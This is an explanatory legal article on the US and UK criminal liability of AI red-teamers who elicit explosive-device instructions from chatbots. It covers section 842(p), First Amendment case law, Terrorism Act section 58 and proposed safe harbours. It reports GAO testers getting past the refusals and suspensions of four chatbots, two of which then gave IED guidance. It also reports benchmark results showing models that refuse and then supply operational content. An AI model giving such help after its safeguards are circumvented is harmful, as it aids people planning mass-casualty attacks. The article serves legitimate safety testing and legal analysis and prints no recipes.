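# Legal exposure and safe harbours when AI red-teamers generate explosive-device instructions

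## What these tests produce and which acts the law looks at

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it behave harmfully, so that someone can measure and fix the fault. The term comes from computer security. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that a red team in that field is a group with permission to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation's systems. AI researchers use the word more loosely, for attempts to draw out almost any behaviour that a developer's rules forbid, with or without the developer's consent.

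Red-teamers may test whether a chatbot will write instructions for an explosive device. A refusal gives the tester little more than a test result, but if the chatbot complies, the tester has instructional material. This means text that would give practical help to someone making an explosive device, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Several countries make it a crime to handle such text in some circumstances, and a good purpose does not automatically exempt the tester.

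### Who does the testing

Developers' own staff test models before and after release. The companies set their own standards for these tests and have no duty to publish the results. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, criticises this arrangement. Developers also bring in contractors and invited specialists, who work on the developer's terms.

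Governments also run their own testing bodies, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. The US centre's agreements with the major laboratories cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They do not clearly cover terrorist use of ordinary explosives, so other testers have to do more of that work.

Other red-teamers include academics and independent testers, whom the developer neither employs nor engages. Most academics are also independent testers. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, is an independent tester. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, and the broadcaster CNN also acted as independent testers when they asked ten chatbots for help planning violence. GMA Network reported that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses.

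The kind of body a tester works for does not determine whose permission the tester has. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, ran the tests behind its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) without telling the developers. GAO therefore had no permission from the companies, although it is part of the state. A contractor usually has a developer's signed permission but none from any government. The phrase "authorised tester" is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether the developer or the state gave permission.

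Longpre and colleagues surveyed the leading AI companies' terms of service in 2024 and found that the terms prohibited independent testing of most sensitive flaws. They also found that some researchers had lost their accounts without warning or appeal.

### Why testers ask about explosives

Red-teamers ask AI models about explosives because attackers have done so. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. The blast caused minor injuries to seven people, according to the Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called it the first case he knew of on US soil in which ChatGPT helped someone build a particular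 device. OpenAI said the chatbot had given information already public on the internet and warned against illegal acts, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* (2025).

Four months later, on 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* (2025). Records from an AI chat application show that he had researched how to make powerful explosions months earlier, according to the US Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* (2025). That account comes from an affidavit against an alleged accomplice, Daniel Park. Newsday reported that Park died in custody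 weeks after his arrest, so no trial tested the account.

Neither case shows that the attacker would have failed without a chatbot. Bartkus was a longtime rocket builder, and law enforcement sources told the Los Angeles Times that he was skilled at assembling explosive devices. In Las Vegas, investigators were still unsure a week later what had set off the blast.

*Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) counts more broadly and reports more than 30 public cases worldwide, linked to more than 70 deaths. The organisation also examined the November 2025 explosion in New Delhi and found that the Al Qaeda-aligned cell responsible had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making,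 according to McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). These counts do not distinguish cases in which a chatbot contributed to a death from those in which it was only linked to one.

In GAO's tests, chatbots assembled information into workable plans within hours, where a person might need weeks or months. The standing objection is that the information was already online, and GAO concedes that it was not new. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, published in July 2026, tried to measure what chatbots add by comparing their answers with what a competent person could gather by web search in a similar time. It called the difference "uplift".

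The organisation graded almost 2,500 responses from 27 models. Around a third gave usable uplift, and 57% were full refusals. In another 15%, the model first refused and then supplied the content. Models refused requests about explosives around 80% of the time, more often than for most other subjects. Still, *Guardrails Under Test*, which reports the same pilot, states that nine of the models produced accurate, usable operational content, including procedures for making explosives.

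Some of these figures probably understate the problem and others overstate it. Each test was a single question in English with no follow-up, so a persistent user might get more, and the tests covered only 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse. But the 27 models included two from which someone had deliberately removed the safeguards, and those two answered nearly everything, which raises the average. An organisation that offers to help developers with this kind of testing also has a stake in the result. Even so, the explosives figure alone is reason to keep testing, because a developer needs to know if a safeguard fails one time in five.

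### One test, from prompt to report

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI tools to damage national security and the economy. In spring 2026, GAO staff sent prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four platforms refused, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the staff got past the safeguards each time. Two platforms then gave information for building and detonating an improvised explosive device meant to cause mass casualties. The other two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. Each platform took less than 12 hours to produce its output.

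At this point the test has produced text and a log, which records what the tester typed and what came back. A test without a log is worthless as evidence. The log often exists in two places, because people can reach a closed model only through its developer's own service, where the developer can see what users are doing. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the tester may hold the only copy. GAO went through more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies, whose representatives said that about a third had drawn harmless answers and about a third refusals, while others had led to something less harmful.

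The next step is grading, in which somebody decides whether the answer would work. GAO did its own research, watched the suggested sites and interviewed experts. GAO's Kevin Walsh said in an interview quoted by FedScoop that the experts confirmed the suggested explosives would detonate. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reported that the site visits showed one plan had roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the target. Grading matters legally as well as scientifically, because an explosives expert usually works outside the testing team, and somebody has to show that expert at least the substance of the answer.

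GAO released its 61-page report on 18 November 2026. The report labels the platforms A to D in its results and includes the companies' replies, but it omits the prompts and what Walsh called the "recipes". Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system but wrote that it could not verify GAO's findings. Google replied that the tests had used earlier models. A benchmark published as a research paper goes through the same stages, but it uses a fixed list of questions and a scoring scheme instead of investigators. *Guardrails Under Test* gives percentages and describes what the worst answers contained.

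### The four acts

A prosecutor can divide a single testing project into four acts, and the tester can be safe on one and exposed to liability on another.

- Producing is causing the text to come into existence by prompting the model. It raises an awkward question of authorship, since the tester asked for the text and the model composed it. An offence of "making" a record has to fit one of those descriptions.
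- Storing is keeping the text, in a log, a spreadsheet of graded answers, a backup or a chat history. Many services save conversations by default, so storing can begin in the same second as producing, without any decision by the tester.
- Sharing is passing the text to particular people: a grader, a colleague, the developer whose model wrote it. If one of them is abroad or is a foreign national, export rules may apply as well, because the text may count as controlled technical data, meaning information whose transfer to foreign countries or foreign nationals may need a licence.
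- Publishing is making the text available to people whom the tester does not choose, in a paper, a public dataset or a talk.

Testers can publish a finding without publishing the text behind it, as GAO did when it reported that two platforms had given bomb-making information. GAO had less room to avoid the other three acts, because checking whether instructions would work requires obtaining them, keeping them for a while and consulting an expert.

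### Conduct, mental element and proof

Most serious offences have two parts. The conduct is what the accused did, such as possessing a document or handing it over. The mental element is what the prosecution must prove the accused intended, knew, believed or disregarded at the time.

Suppose a tester who means to report a fault and a person planning an attack have the same file of instructional material on their laptops. The US federal offence of distributing bomb-making information depends on what the distributor intended or knew about its use, so if both of them send the file to a colleague, their states of mind may determine who has committed a crime. The UK offence of possessing information useful to a terrorist can apply to both people before either sends anything. The tester then has to rely on the defence of reasonable excuse, which a court judges on the facts of the case.

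Whether something is an element of the offence or a defence determines who has to prove what in court. The prosecution must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt. If the offence requires intent and the prosecution cannot prove it, the tester need not explain anything. It is normally up to the accused to raise a defence. Some defences require the accused to bring only enough evidence to raise the point, after which the prosecution must disprove it. Others require the accused to prove the defence, usually to the lower standard of "more likely than not". Testers may therefore need evidence of their purpose, and a test plan written before the first prompt is much better evidence than an explanation given after an arrest.

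### Five kinds of protection

A safe harbour is a rule or promise that protects specified conduct from a specified legal consequence if set conditions are met. The term covers arrangements that vary widely in strength, mainly depending on whom they bind.

| Protection | What it does | Whom it binds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception in the offence | Takes the conduct outside the crime altogether | Police, prosecutors and courts in the country that enacted it | Other offences, civil claims, foreign law |
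| Statutory defence | Leads to acquittal although the conduct fits the offence | The court that tries the case | Arrest, search and charge while the facts are in dispute |
| State permit | Allows a named person or a defined activity in advance | The state that issued it, within the permit's terms | Anything outside those terms, the developer's contract rights, foreign law |
| Prosecution policy | Announces when prosecutors will not bring charges | The prosecutors who issued it, usually as guidance only | The offence itself, other prosecutors, civil claims, a change of policy |
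| Private promise not to sue | Gives up the company's own claims against testers who keep to its conditions | The company that made it | All criminal liability, claims by anyone else |

A permit is valid only to the extent that a statute gives the issuing official power to authorise the conduct. A supportive letter from an official without that power is not a permit, though it may help to show good faith.

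Under the best-known prosecution policy in this field, which the US Justice Department issued in 2022, "good-faith security research should not be charged". The department defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a manner designed to avoid harm, where the results serve mainly to promote security or safety. Longpre and colleagues extend that definition to AI "safety research", including attempts to draw out any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids. Their extension is sensible and fits the broader sense of good-faith research, which is testing done to find and fix faults by methods designed to avoid harm. But it is not the department's policy, so a tester with a file of instructional material cannot assume that a policy about access to computers also covers the contents of the file.

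Longpre and colleagues ask AI developers to make two promises. Under a "legal safe harbor", a developer would agree not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and under a "technical safe harbor", it would agree not to suspend their accounts. Both would remove real obstacles. A suspended account, for example, can abruptly end a project. Neither promise could stop a prosecution, because a company cannot waive the criminal law.

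Legislators can also combine these forms. For example, the technology testing defence in the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 combines a permit with a statutory defence, through a power to give state-authorised testers a defence to listed offences. A developer's permission does not count as state authorisation, and even a state-authorised tester has to check that the offence in question is listed.

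## United States criminal law: intent and the distribution of bomb-making information

The main federal offence relevant to American testers is section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code. It applies to people who pass on bomb-making information intending it to be used for violence, or knowing that the recipient plans to use it that way. It does not cover merely having the information, so a tester who gets instructions out of a chatbot and keeps them is safer in the United States than in the United Kingdom. Most of the risk begins when the tester sends the instructions to somebody else.

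### How Congress came to write the offence

Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted instructions for a similar bomb online. That June, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute such information while intending or knowing that someone would use it for a crime. The Senate approved the proposal, but House and Senate negotiators removed it from the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 and told the Attorney General to study the subject instead.

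The resulting Department of Justice report (1997) found that anyone could easily get detailed bomb-making instructions. The Library of Congress held at least 50 publications largely devoted to the subject, and an official found the titles of more than 110 texts through a single website. Circumstantial evidence suggested that bombers had relied on such material.

The department also found a gap in the law. A person was guilty of aiding a federal crime only if someone committed it. Conspiracy did not have that limit, but it required an agreement. Someone who hoped for an explosion and gave instructions to a would-be bomber could therefore often escape federal prosecution if police arrested the bomber before the attack.

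Feinstein's draft would have closed the gap, but the department doubted that the word "knows" would have the effect she wanted. When a law refers to knowledge of a future event, courts usually require the accused to have been practically certain it would happen. Few people can be that certain a stranger will carry out a plan. The department recommended that the law refer instead to knowledge of the recipient's present intention. It thought prosecutors should then have to prove only that the distributor was aware of a "high probability" that the recipient had a criminal purpose.

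Congress took most of this advice in 1999. It attached the offence to a bill for the relief of the Kerr-McGee Corporation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). The final version left out the department's suggestion that the offence also cover information meant for crimes under state law.

### What the prosecution must prove

The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* divides the offence into paragraphs (A) and (B), which describe almost the same conduct. The accused must have taught or demonstrated how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or distributed "by any means" information relating "in whole or in part" to its manufacture or use. The text does not require the information to be accurate, complete or secret, so a chatbot's faulty instructions could count.

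The Congressional Research Service noted that courts had already treated email as distribution under other laws. It also thought a court might extend the offence to advice on obtaining ingredients or escaping afterwards. The definition of "explosive" includes fire bombs and blasting materials, so a tester cannot assume that information with an industrial use falls outside the law.

The two paragraphs differ in their mental element:

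- Paragraph (A) requires intent that the information be used for, or in furtherance of, a federal crime of violence. It does not require a particular recipient.
- Paragraph (B) requires the accused to pass the information to a person while knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime. The accused need not want the crime to happen.

A federal crime of violence is a federal offence one of whose elements is the use, attempted use or threatened use of physical force against a person or property. In 2003 the definition also included felonies that by their nature carried a substantial risk of force, but the Supreme Court held that wording too vague in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018).

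The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a fine of $250,000, or $500,000 for an organisation. People who conspire to commit the offence face the same maximum. Companies can commit it as well as individuals, but government bodies cannot, so GAO as an agency falls outside the section. The section still covers its staff as individuals, but they are protected because they had no violent purpose and knew of none.

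### Applying the elements to a tester

Consider an independent tester who prompts a model until it produces instructional material, saves the answer and emails it to the developer.

Prompting fits the conduct element poorly, because the tester has received information but has not yet taught it or sent it to anyone. Paragraph (B) is an especially poor fit because it requires the accused to know a recipient's intentions, and the only recipient so far is the tester.

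Saving the answer does not violate section 842(p), which does not criminalise possession, but the file can still become evidence. The Department of Justice observed in 1997 that possession of bomb-making literature is often strong circumstantial evidence that a suspect used it. That inference is reasonable when police also find a half-built device, but much weaker when they find a spreadsheet of scores for several chatbots.

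Emailing the answer to the developer is distribution. Reporting the fault this way is the most responsible thing the tester can do, but it meets the conduct element, so only the mental element keeps it from being a crime. Under paragraph (A), the prosecution would have to prove that the tester intended the text to serve a violent crime, even though the tester sent it so that the developer could fix a fault. Under paragraph (B), it would have to prove that the tester knew the recipient was planning such a crime. Neither is plausible on ordinary facts. The same reasoning applies to emailing the answer to an explosives expert for grading.

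The statute has no exception for research, but a tester with an honest purpose does not need one, because they lack the mental state the offence requires.

A tester's legal risk increases if a recipient shows signs of a violent purpose. For example, a stranger might read about the test, ask for the full outputs and mention a grievance against a particular federal office. A tester who sends the file anyway cannot rely on the fact that the stranger never stated a plan, at least if courts accept the department's view that awareness of a high probability is enough. Good-faith research does not prevent liability under paragraph (B) if the researcher knows what the recipient intends.

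### How prosecutors have proved intent

Sherman Austin ran an anarchist website that carried a "protest guide" with bomb-making instructions. He denied writing the guide, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. He pleaded guilty under paragraph (A), according to *The Strange and Tragic Case of Sherman Martin Austin* (2003), a sympathetic account in CounterPunch. In August 2003 a federal judge sentenced Austin, then 20, to a year in prison, more than the prosecutor had recommended.

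The evidence of intent was Austin's own admission, reported in HITB's *Anarchist Web Site Lands Man in Jail* (2003), that he posted links about bombs so that people could build and use them during demonstrations. He had argued on his website, broadly correctly, that distributing the information was legal without intent. His case also matters for AI-written text because he could be guilty of distributing instructions whether or not he had written them.

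Jarrett Smith, an infantry soldier at Fort Riley, Kansas, had talked online about travelling to Ukraine to fight with a violent far-right group. The FBI heard that he was giving people guidance on social media about building explosive devices, and in September 2019 he sent specific instructions to someone working undercover for the bureau. He pleaded guilty to two counts and received 30 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Fort Riley Soldier Sentenced For Distributing Info on Napalm, IEDs* (2020). His lawyer had asked for 15 months. Army Times' *Satanist ex-soldier sentenced to 2 years in bomb plot* (2020) reports that the sentence was at the bottom of the range that federal guidelines recommended for a first offender. Because Smith pleaded guilty, prosecutors never had to prove his intent to a jury.

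Beau Merryman's messages showed his intent more directly. In the autumn of 2019 he gave covert FBI employees detailed bomb-making instructions and told them to use the devices against federal law enforcement and critical infrastructure. He pleaded guilty and received 41 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Marion County Man Sentenced for Distributing Bombmaking Instructions*.

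The leading case under paragraph (B) is *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur*. Arthur sold military-style manuals and training in North Carolina. According to Judge Agee's opinion (2025), an FBI informant told Arthur that federal firearms agents had been to the informant's house and would probably return, and that he wanted to be ready. Arthur spent the next three hours teaching him how to fortify the house against them, including with explosives. The jury heard a recording of the meeting and convicted Arthur after two hours. He received the maximum 20 years for the teaching and 25 years in total, including a term for a weapons offence.

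Smith, Merryman and Arthur were all dealing with people who worked for the FBI, so no real attack was coming, but Section 842(p) does not require one. This makes the accused's words especially important, which is a problem for red-teamers because they often pretend to be someone else. A tester's log may contain a first-person statement of a plan to kill people, typed to see whether the model would refuse. An investigator who finds the log without its context could read that statement as a confession. A dated test plan that lists the invented characters and explains why each one is there provides that context.

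### Other ways to become liable

Several other federal laws can apply to bomb-making information. The table compares them with section 842(p) and with a New York offence.

| Law | Conduct | Mental element | Must someone go on to commit the crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 842(p)(2)(A) | Teaching, demonstrating or distributing | Intent that the information serve a federal crime of violence | No |
| 842(p)(2)(B) | The same, to a person | Knowledge that this person intends such a crime | No |
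| 231, civil disorder | Teaching or demonstrating to another person | Intent or knowledge that the teaching will serve a civil disorder, as courts have read it | No |
| 371, conspiracy | Agreeing to commit a federal crime, followed by a step towards it | Intent that the crime take place | No |
| 2, aiding and abetting | Helping someone commit a federal crime | Intent to help the crime succeed | Yes |
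| 373, solicitation | Trying to persuade someone to commit a violent federal felony | Intent that the person commit it, with strong supporting evidence | No |
| 2339A, material support | Providing support or resources | Knowledge or intent that they will serve a listed terrorist crime | No |
| 2339B, material support | Providing support or resources to a designated foreign terrorist organisation | Knowledge that the organisation is designated or engages in terrorism | No |
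| New York criminal facilitation | Giving a person the means or opportunity to commit a crime | Belief that the person probably intends a crime | Yes |

Section 231 poses less risk to a tester than its wording suggests. It punishes someone who teaches the making or use of explosives while "having reason to know" that others will use the lesson in a civil disorder, which means violence by a group of three or more. Its literal wording could cover a careless teacher, but two federal appeals courts, in 1969 and 1972, read the section narrowly to avoid a conflict with the First Amendment. The later decision required intent or knowledge. The Department of Justice also doubted that "teaches or demonstrates" would cover the sale of a manual to an unknown customer, and an emailed test report has even less connection to a civil disorder.

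Conspiracy and aiding both require the accused to join in the criminal purpose. Selling something to a person the seller knows will misuse it is not by itself an agreement to commit the crime. A tester who reports to a developer has an even weaker connection to any criminal plan.

#### Material support for terrorism

The material-support laws punish people who provide terrorists with money, training, expert advice or other support. In 1997 the Department of Justice was unsure whether a bomb-making manual counted as support under section 2339A, which then covered "training" and "other physical assets". By 2003 the definition also included expert advice, and the Congressional Research Service considered it broad enough to cover bomb-making instruction. Congress widened the definition again in 2004 to include intangible property and services, so it is now unlikely to exclude a manual just because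 it is a text file.

Section 2339A still requires the accused to know or intend that the support will be used for a listed crime, and an ordinary tester does neither. But Section 2339B applies whatever the accused wanted the support to achieve. If a tester knowingly gives instructional material to a member of a designated organisation to learn whether an experienced bomb-maker would find it useful, the research purpose may be no defence. Testers who study extremist channels should therefore never try out a model's answers on the people in them.

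Prosecutors can also combine these offences against someone who publishes online. According to the Department of Justice, Dallas Humber, a leader of the Terrorgram Collective, was sentenced to 30 years in prison for soliciting hate crimes, soliciting the killing of federal officials and conspiring to provide material support. Her conduct was far from testing, since she used online platforms to call for attacks, but the case shows that prosecutors need not rely on section 842(p), which has a 20-year maximum.

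#### State law

State offences can have a weaker mental element. New York's facilitation law, as the Department of Justice described it in 1997, applies to someone who gives another person the means to commit a crime while believing it "probable", rather than knowing, that the person intends one. The law applies only if the help leads to a crime, so it creates little risk for a tester whose outputs stay with a developer and a grader. The risk is greater for a tester who gives the outputs to someone suspicious who then causes an explosion. Other states have their own rules, and complying with federal law does not guarantee complying with theirs.

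### What the First Amendment protects

The First Amendment stops Congress and the states from restricting speech, with some exceptions. First Amendment cases matter most to a tester who wants to publish, because the tester won't know who the readers are and some may be dangerous.

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may not punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking unless the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. A benchmark paper would easily pass this test, since it does not urge anyone to do anything. But the test concerns advocacy, and a recipe may contain only instructions, so *Brandenburg* leaves open how far the Constitution protects a recipe published without comment.

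The Department of Justice's answer depended on how the instructions reach the reader. It concluded that the First Amendment offers little or no protection to someone who gives instructions to a particular person in order to help with a crime, even if the same facts are in a library. The department compared this to giving robbers a bank's blueprint, where it makes no difference that the blueprint came from a textbook.

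The Supreme Court has held that the government can punish someone for publishing true, lawfully obtained information only to serve an interest "of the highest order", and only by narrow means. The department accepted that keeping bomb-making information from violent people might be such an interest, but thought a ban on publishing the manuals to the general public would almost certainly fail because the same information would remain available elsewhere.

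This reasoning helps testers, but its strength depends on what the model wrote. GAO conceded that the information in its tests was not new. If a model produced a better method than any a reader could find, the argument from public availability would be weaker. A tester who publishes the full answers with a high "uplift" score would supply evidence against that argument.

#### *Rice v. Paladin*

The publisher Paladin sold *Hit Man*, a book of instructions for contract killing. James Perry bought it and followed several of its instructions when he murdered three people in Maryland. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding the murders. For the purposes of its constitutional argument, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book and had known that they would.

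The trial court ruled for Paladin in 1996. In 1997 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, held that the First Amendment did not protect the book on those facts. Paladin's concession makes the case easy to distinguish from one about a research paper. The appeals court also recognised that the First Amendment may sometimes prevent liability when a publisher merely foresees or knows that someone could misuse the information. It did not say exactly when, so a tester who publishes a recipe is in an uncertain position under *Rice*, though a much better one than Paladin's.

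Intent can be hard to prove against a publisher who has no contact with readers. The Department of Justice suggested looking at whether a manual declares a criminal purpose, whether the publisher markets it to criminals and whether the information has any other use. The last factor could count against testers, because instructions for an improvised weapon have few lawful uses and other researchers can usually assess a safeguard from the test scores. Publishing the instructions would not prove a criminal purpose, but it would give a prosecutor reason to ask why the testers published them.

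#### *Arthur* and the known recipient

Arthur argued on appeal that paragraph (B) covers so much protected speech that no court should enforce it against anyone. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument by two votes to one on 3 December 2025. Judge Agee reasoned that someone who teaches bomb-making to a person he knows is planning violence has in effect helped with the crime. Such teaching is "speech integral to criminal conduct", a category the First Amendment does not protect.

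The majority said that the recipient would lack the means to commit the crime without the teaching. This is often untrue, since the department found so much bomb-making information in libraries in 1997 and much more is available now. But the conclusion does not depend on that claim, because a person who hands a weapon to a murderer has helped even if the murderer could easily have bought the same one elsewhere.

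For testers, the most useful point in the opinion is that the accused must know about the recipient's plan when the teaching or distribution happens. Agee gives the example of someone who sends a bomb-making book to ten people, one of whom later writes back to announce a violent plan. The sender has not broken paragraph (B), because the distribution was already over. The majority also thought that paragraph (B) concerns information directed to a specified person or persons and that paragraph (A) fits broad publication better, though it did not have to decide that last point.

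A tester who posts a paper online is therefore unlikely to break paragraph (B) just because a violent person reads it. If that person then asks for the missing details, any reply is a new act of distribution by a tester who now knows about the plan.

Judge Roger Gregory dissented, warning that the decision could chill free speech (Daley, 2025, *4th Circ. Upholds 25-Year Sentence For Bomb Instruction*). The majority had considered examples such as a physics teacher who avoids lessons about explosions, and found them far-fetched because the teacher would not know of any student's violent plan. This is a convincing reading of the statute, but it is less reassuring to a researcher who has to decide, before any court has ruled, how much suspicion amounts to knowledge.

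The Fourth Circuit's decision does not bind federal courts in the rest of the country. The court has since ruled on dangerous speech again, in *United States v. Al-Timimi*. Casemine's *4th Circuit Case Commentaries*, which covered that ruling in January 2026, describes it as requiring either imminence or intent or assistance aimed at a specific crime before speech loses protection. That is consistent with *Arthur*, where the recipient had described a specific confrontation.

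#### *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court considered section 2339B. The challengers wanted, among other things, to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a designated terrorist organisation, how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully. The Court held that Congress could forbid even this, accepting that help with lawful activities can free resources for violence and give a terrorist group legitimacy.

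The decision allows the government to punish support given to, or coordinated with, a designated foreign group, but the Court said the law did not reach independent advocacy. A tester who publishes a recipe to the world without any contact with such a group is in a different position from the challengers. The Court did not rule on general publication of weapons instructions, and it said it was not suggesting that Congress could apply the same ban to support for domestic organisations.

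Together, these cases make a prosecution for an honest research publication unlikely to succeed, but prosecutors could still bring one. None of the cases gives testers a right to publish everything a model produces.

### Who distributes what a model writes?

Section 842(p) dates from a time when people wrote, copied and sent bomb-making instructions. With a chatbot, the user asks, a model composes the answer and a company's computers deliver it. Prosecutors could treat the user or the developer as the distributor, or conclude that nobody committed the offence.

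A user is unlikely to count as a distributor while the text remains in the chat. A user who forwards or posts it becomes a distributor in the ordinary sense, and Austin's case suggests that arguing that the model wrote it would not help. Federal law also punishes anyone who wilfully causes another to do something that would be a crime. A prosecutor might argue that a user with a violent plan causes the developer to distribute the instructions. That argument is strained, because the user would be causing a delivery to himself, and it would still fail against a tester with no violent plan.

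The developer fits the conduct element better. It operates the service that sends the text, a company counts as a "person" under the section, and the words "by any means" are broad. Proving the mental element would be much harder. A company generally knows things through its employees, and usually none of them reads an answer before the user does. Being generally aware that some customers are dangerous does not amount to knowing that a particular customer intends a particular kind of crime.

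If an employee reads a user's plan for an attack and leaves the account open, and the chatbot then gives the user bomb-making instructions, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew about the plan at the time of distribution. The timing rule in *Arthur* would protect the company only for answers it sent before the employee read the plan.

For an open-weight model, the developer's connection is more remote, because it released the model before the user typed anything and cannot see the conversation. One could argue that the model contains information about explosives, so releasing it was distribution. Even then, the prosecution would need evidence that the developer had a violent purpose or knew of a recipient who did.

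The remaining possibility is that nobody is guilty. A model is neither an individual nor a company, so a federal court could not convict it as a "person". If the user has not passed the text on and nobody at the developer knew of a violent plan, there may be no one who had the required mental element. This is a normal result in criminal law, though it can be hard to accept after an attack.

#### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

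According to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), Florida prosecutors have issued criminal subpoenas to OpenAI and are investigating whether it is liable for information that the attacker in a mass shooting at Florida State University obtained from ChatGPT while planning it. James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, said that "if that bot were a person", it would face a charge as a principal in first-degree murder.

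As the comparison shows, the case is ambitious but difficult. A principal here includes someone who helps another person commit a crime, and that liability normally depends on what the helper intended. The bot is not a person, so prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI or someone who works there had that intent. The investigation also concerns a shooting and rests on a different legal theory from distribution of bomb-making information under section 842(p).

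By late September 2026 the public legal action had moved to the civil courts. Uthmeier had sued OpenAI on 1 June, and *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described the criminal side as an inquiry into possible charges. *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reports that on 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, arguing that the company had admitted it could not regulate its own technology. Earlier that month he had proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes, according to *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026). The proposal suggests that existing law may not apply easily to such cases.

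Florida is investigating a developer, and its theory does not threaten a tester who reports a fault, though it could affect what happens to the report. A prosecutor who wants to know what a company understood about its chatbot has good reason to demand the company's red-teaming records, including emails from independent testers. A tester's report could help show that the company knew its safeguards were failing, though it would not prove that the company knew about a particular attacker. It would also put the tester's own words, prompts and invented characters in front of investigators.

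## United Kingdom criminal law: possession of information useful to a terrorist

In the United Kingdom, a tester can commit an offence without sharing the model's answer with anyone. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, or to view it online. The prosecution does not have to prove that the accused wanted to help a terrorist, so an honest tester has to rely on the defence of reasonable excuse.

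The offence can also apply to people who tested abroad. In the Court of Appeal case *R v AY* (2010), the defendant argued that he had downloaded explosives manuals in Sweden, where he said it was legal to have them. The court noted that the charge concerned what he possessed in the UK on the day of his arrest. An American tester who has complied with section 842(p) may therefore need a legal excuse for bringing the test log into the UK on a laptop.

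Border officers can use counter-terrorism powers to examine travellers without suspecting them of anything (Jonathan Hall, *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, 2026). When Hall wrote, they could keep a device for up to seven days, and the government was proposing to double that. Hall, a barrister, was the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation until November 2026. The reviewer reports to Parliament each year on how the terrorism laws are working.

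### Collecting, possessing and viewing

Parliament widened section 58 in April 2019. A person can now commit the offence by:

- collecting information of the relevant kind or making a record of it, including by downloading it;
- possessing a document or record that contains it, including an electronic one;
- viewing such a document or record over the internet, or otherwise gaining access to it there.

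A tester who copies a chatbot's answer into a spreadsheet makes a record and then possesses it. Prompting alone may also be enough for the offence, because whether someone "collects" information largely doesn't depend on who wrote it. Someone who gathers instructions from a website collects them even though another person wrote them, and a court would probably see little difference if a model wrote them in answer to a question.

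A tester who reads the answer on screen and saves nothing has a better argument against liability. The viewing offence requires a "document or record", and an unsaved answer may be neither. But a user who can reopen and delete an automatically saved chat arguably has control of a record.

### Which answers count

In *R v K*, the Court of Appeal set the basic test that the information must be likely to give practical assistance to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism (New Law Journal, 2008). A document that only encourages terrorism is outside section 58, although other offences may cover it. In *R v AY*, the court distinguished information that gives such assistance from material "of general use to any person", so a railway timetable would not count merely because a bomber might consult one.

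Terrorism broadly means using or threatening serious violence to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Usually the action must also aim to influence a government or intimidate the public, but this condition does not apply when it involves explosives or firearms. Bomb-making manuals are therefore among the clearest examples of information useful to a terrorist. The defendant in *R v AY* did not dispute that his explosives handbook qualified. In 2021 a Manchester jury convicted Oliver Bel of possessing *The Anarchist's Cookbook*, and he was sentenced to two years in custody, according to Crimeline's summary of *R v Bel*.

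Most of what red-teamers collect is less useful than a manual. Section 58 clearly does not cover a refusal or a general account of why some chemicals are unstable, but it does cover detailed instructions that would work. Faulty instructions are harder to classify. A tester could argue that they give nobody practical assistance, but a prosecutor could reply that a competent reader would correct the mistake.

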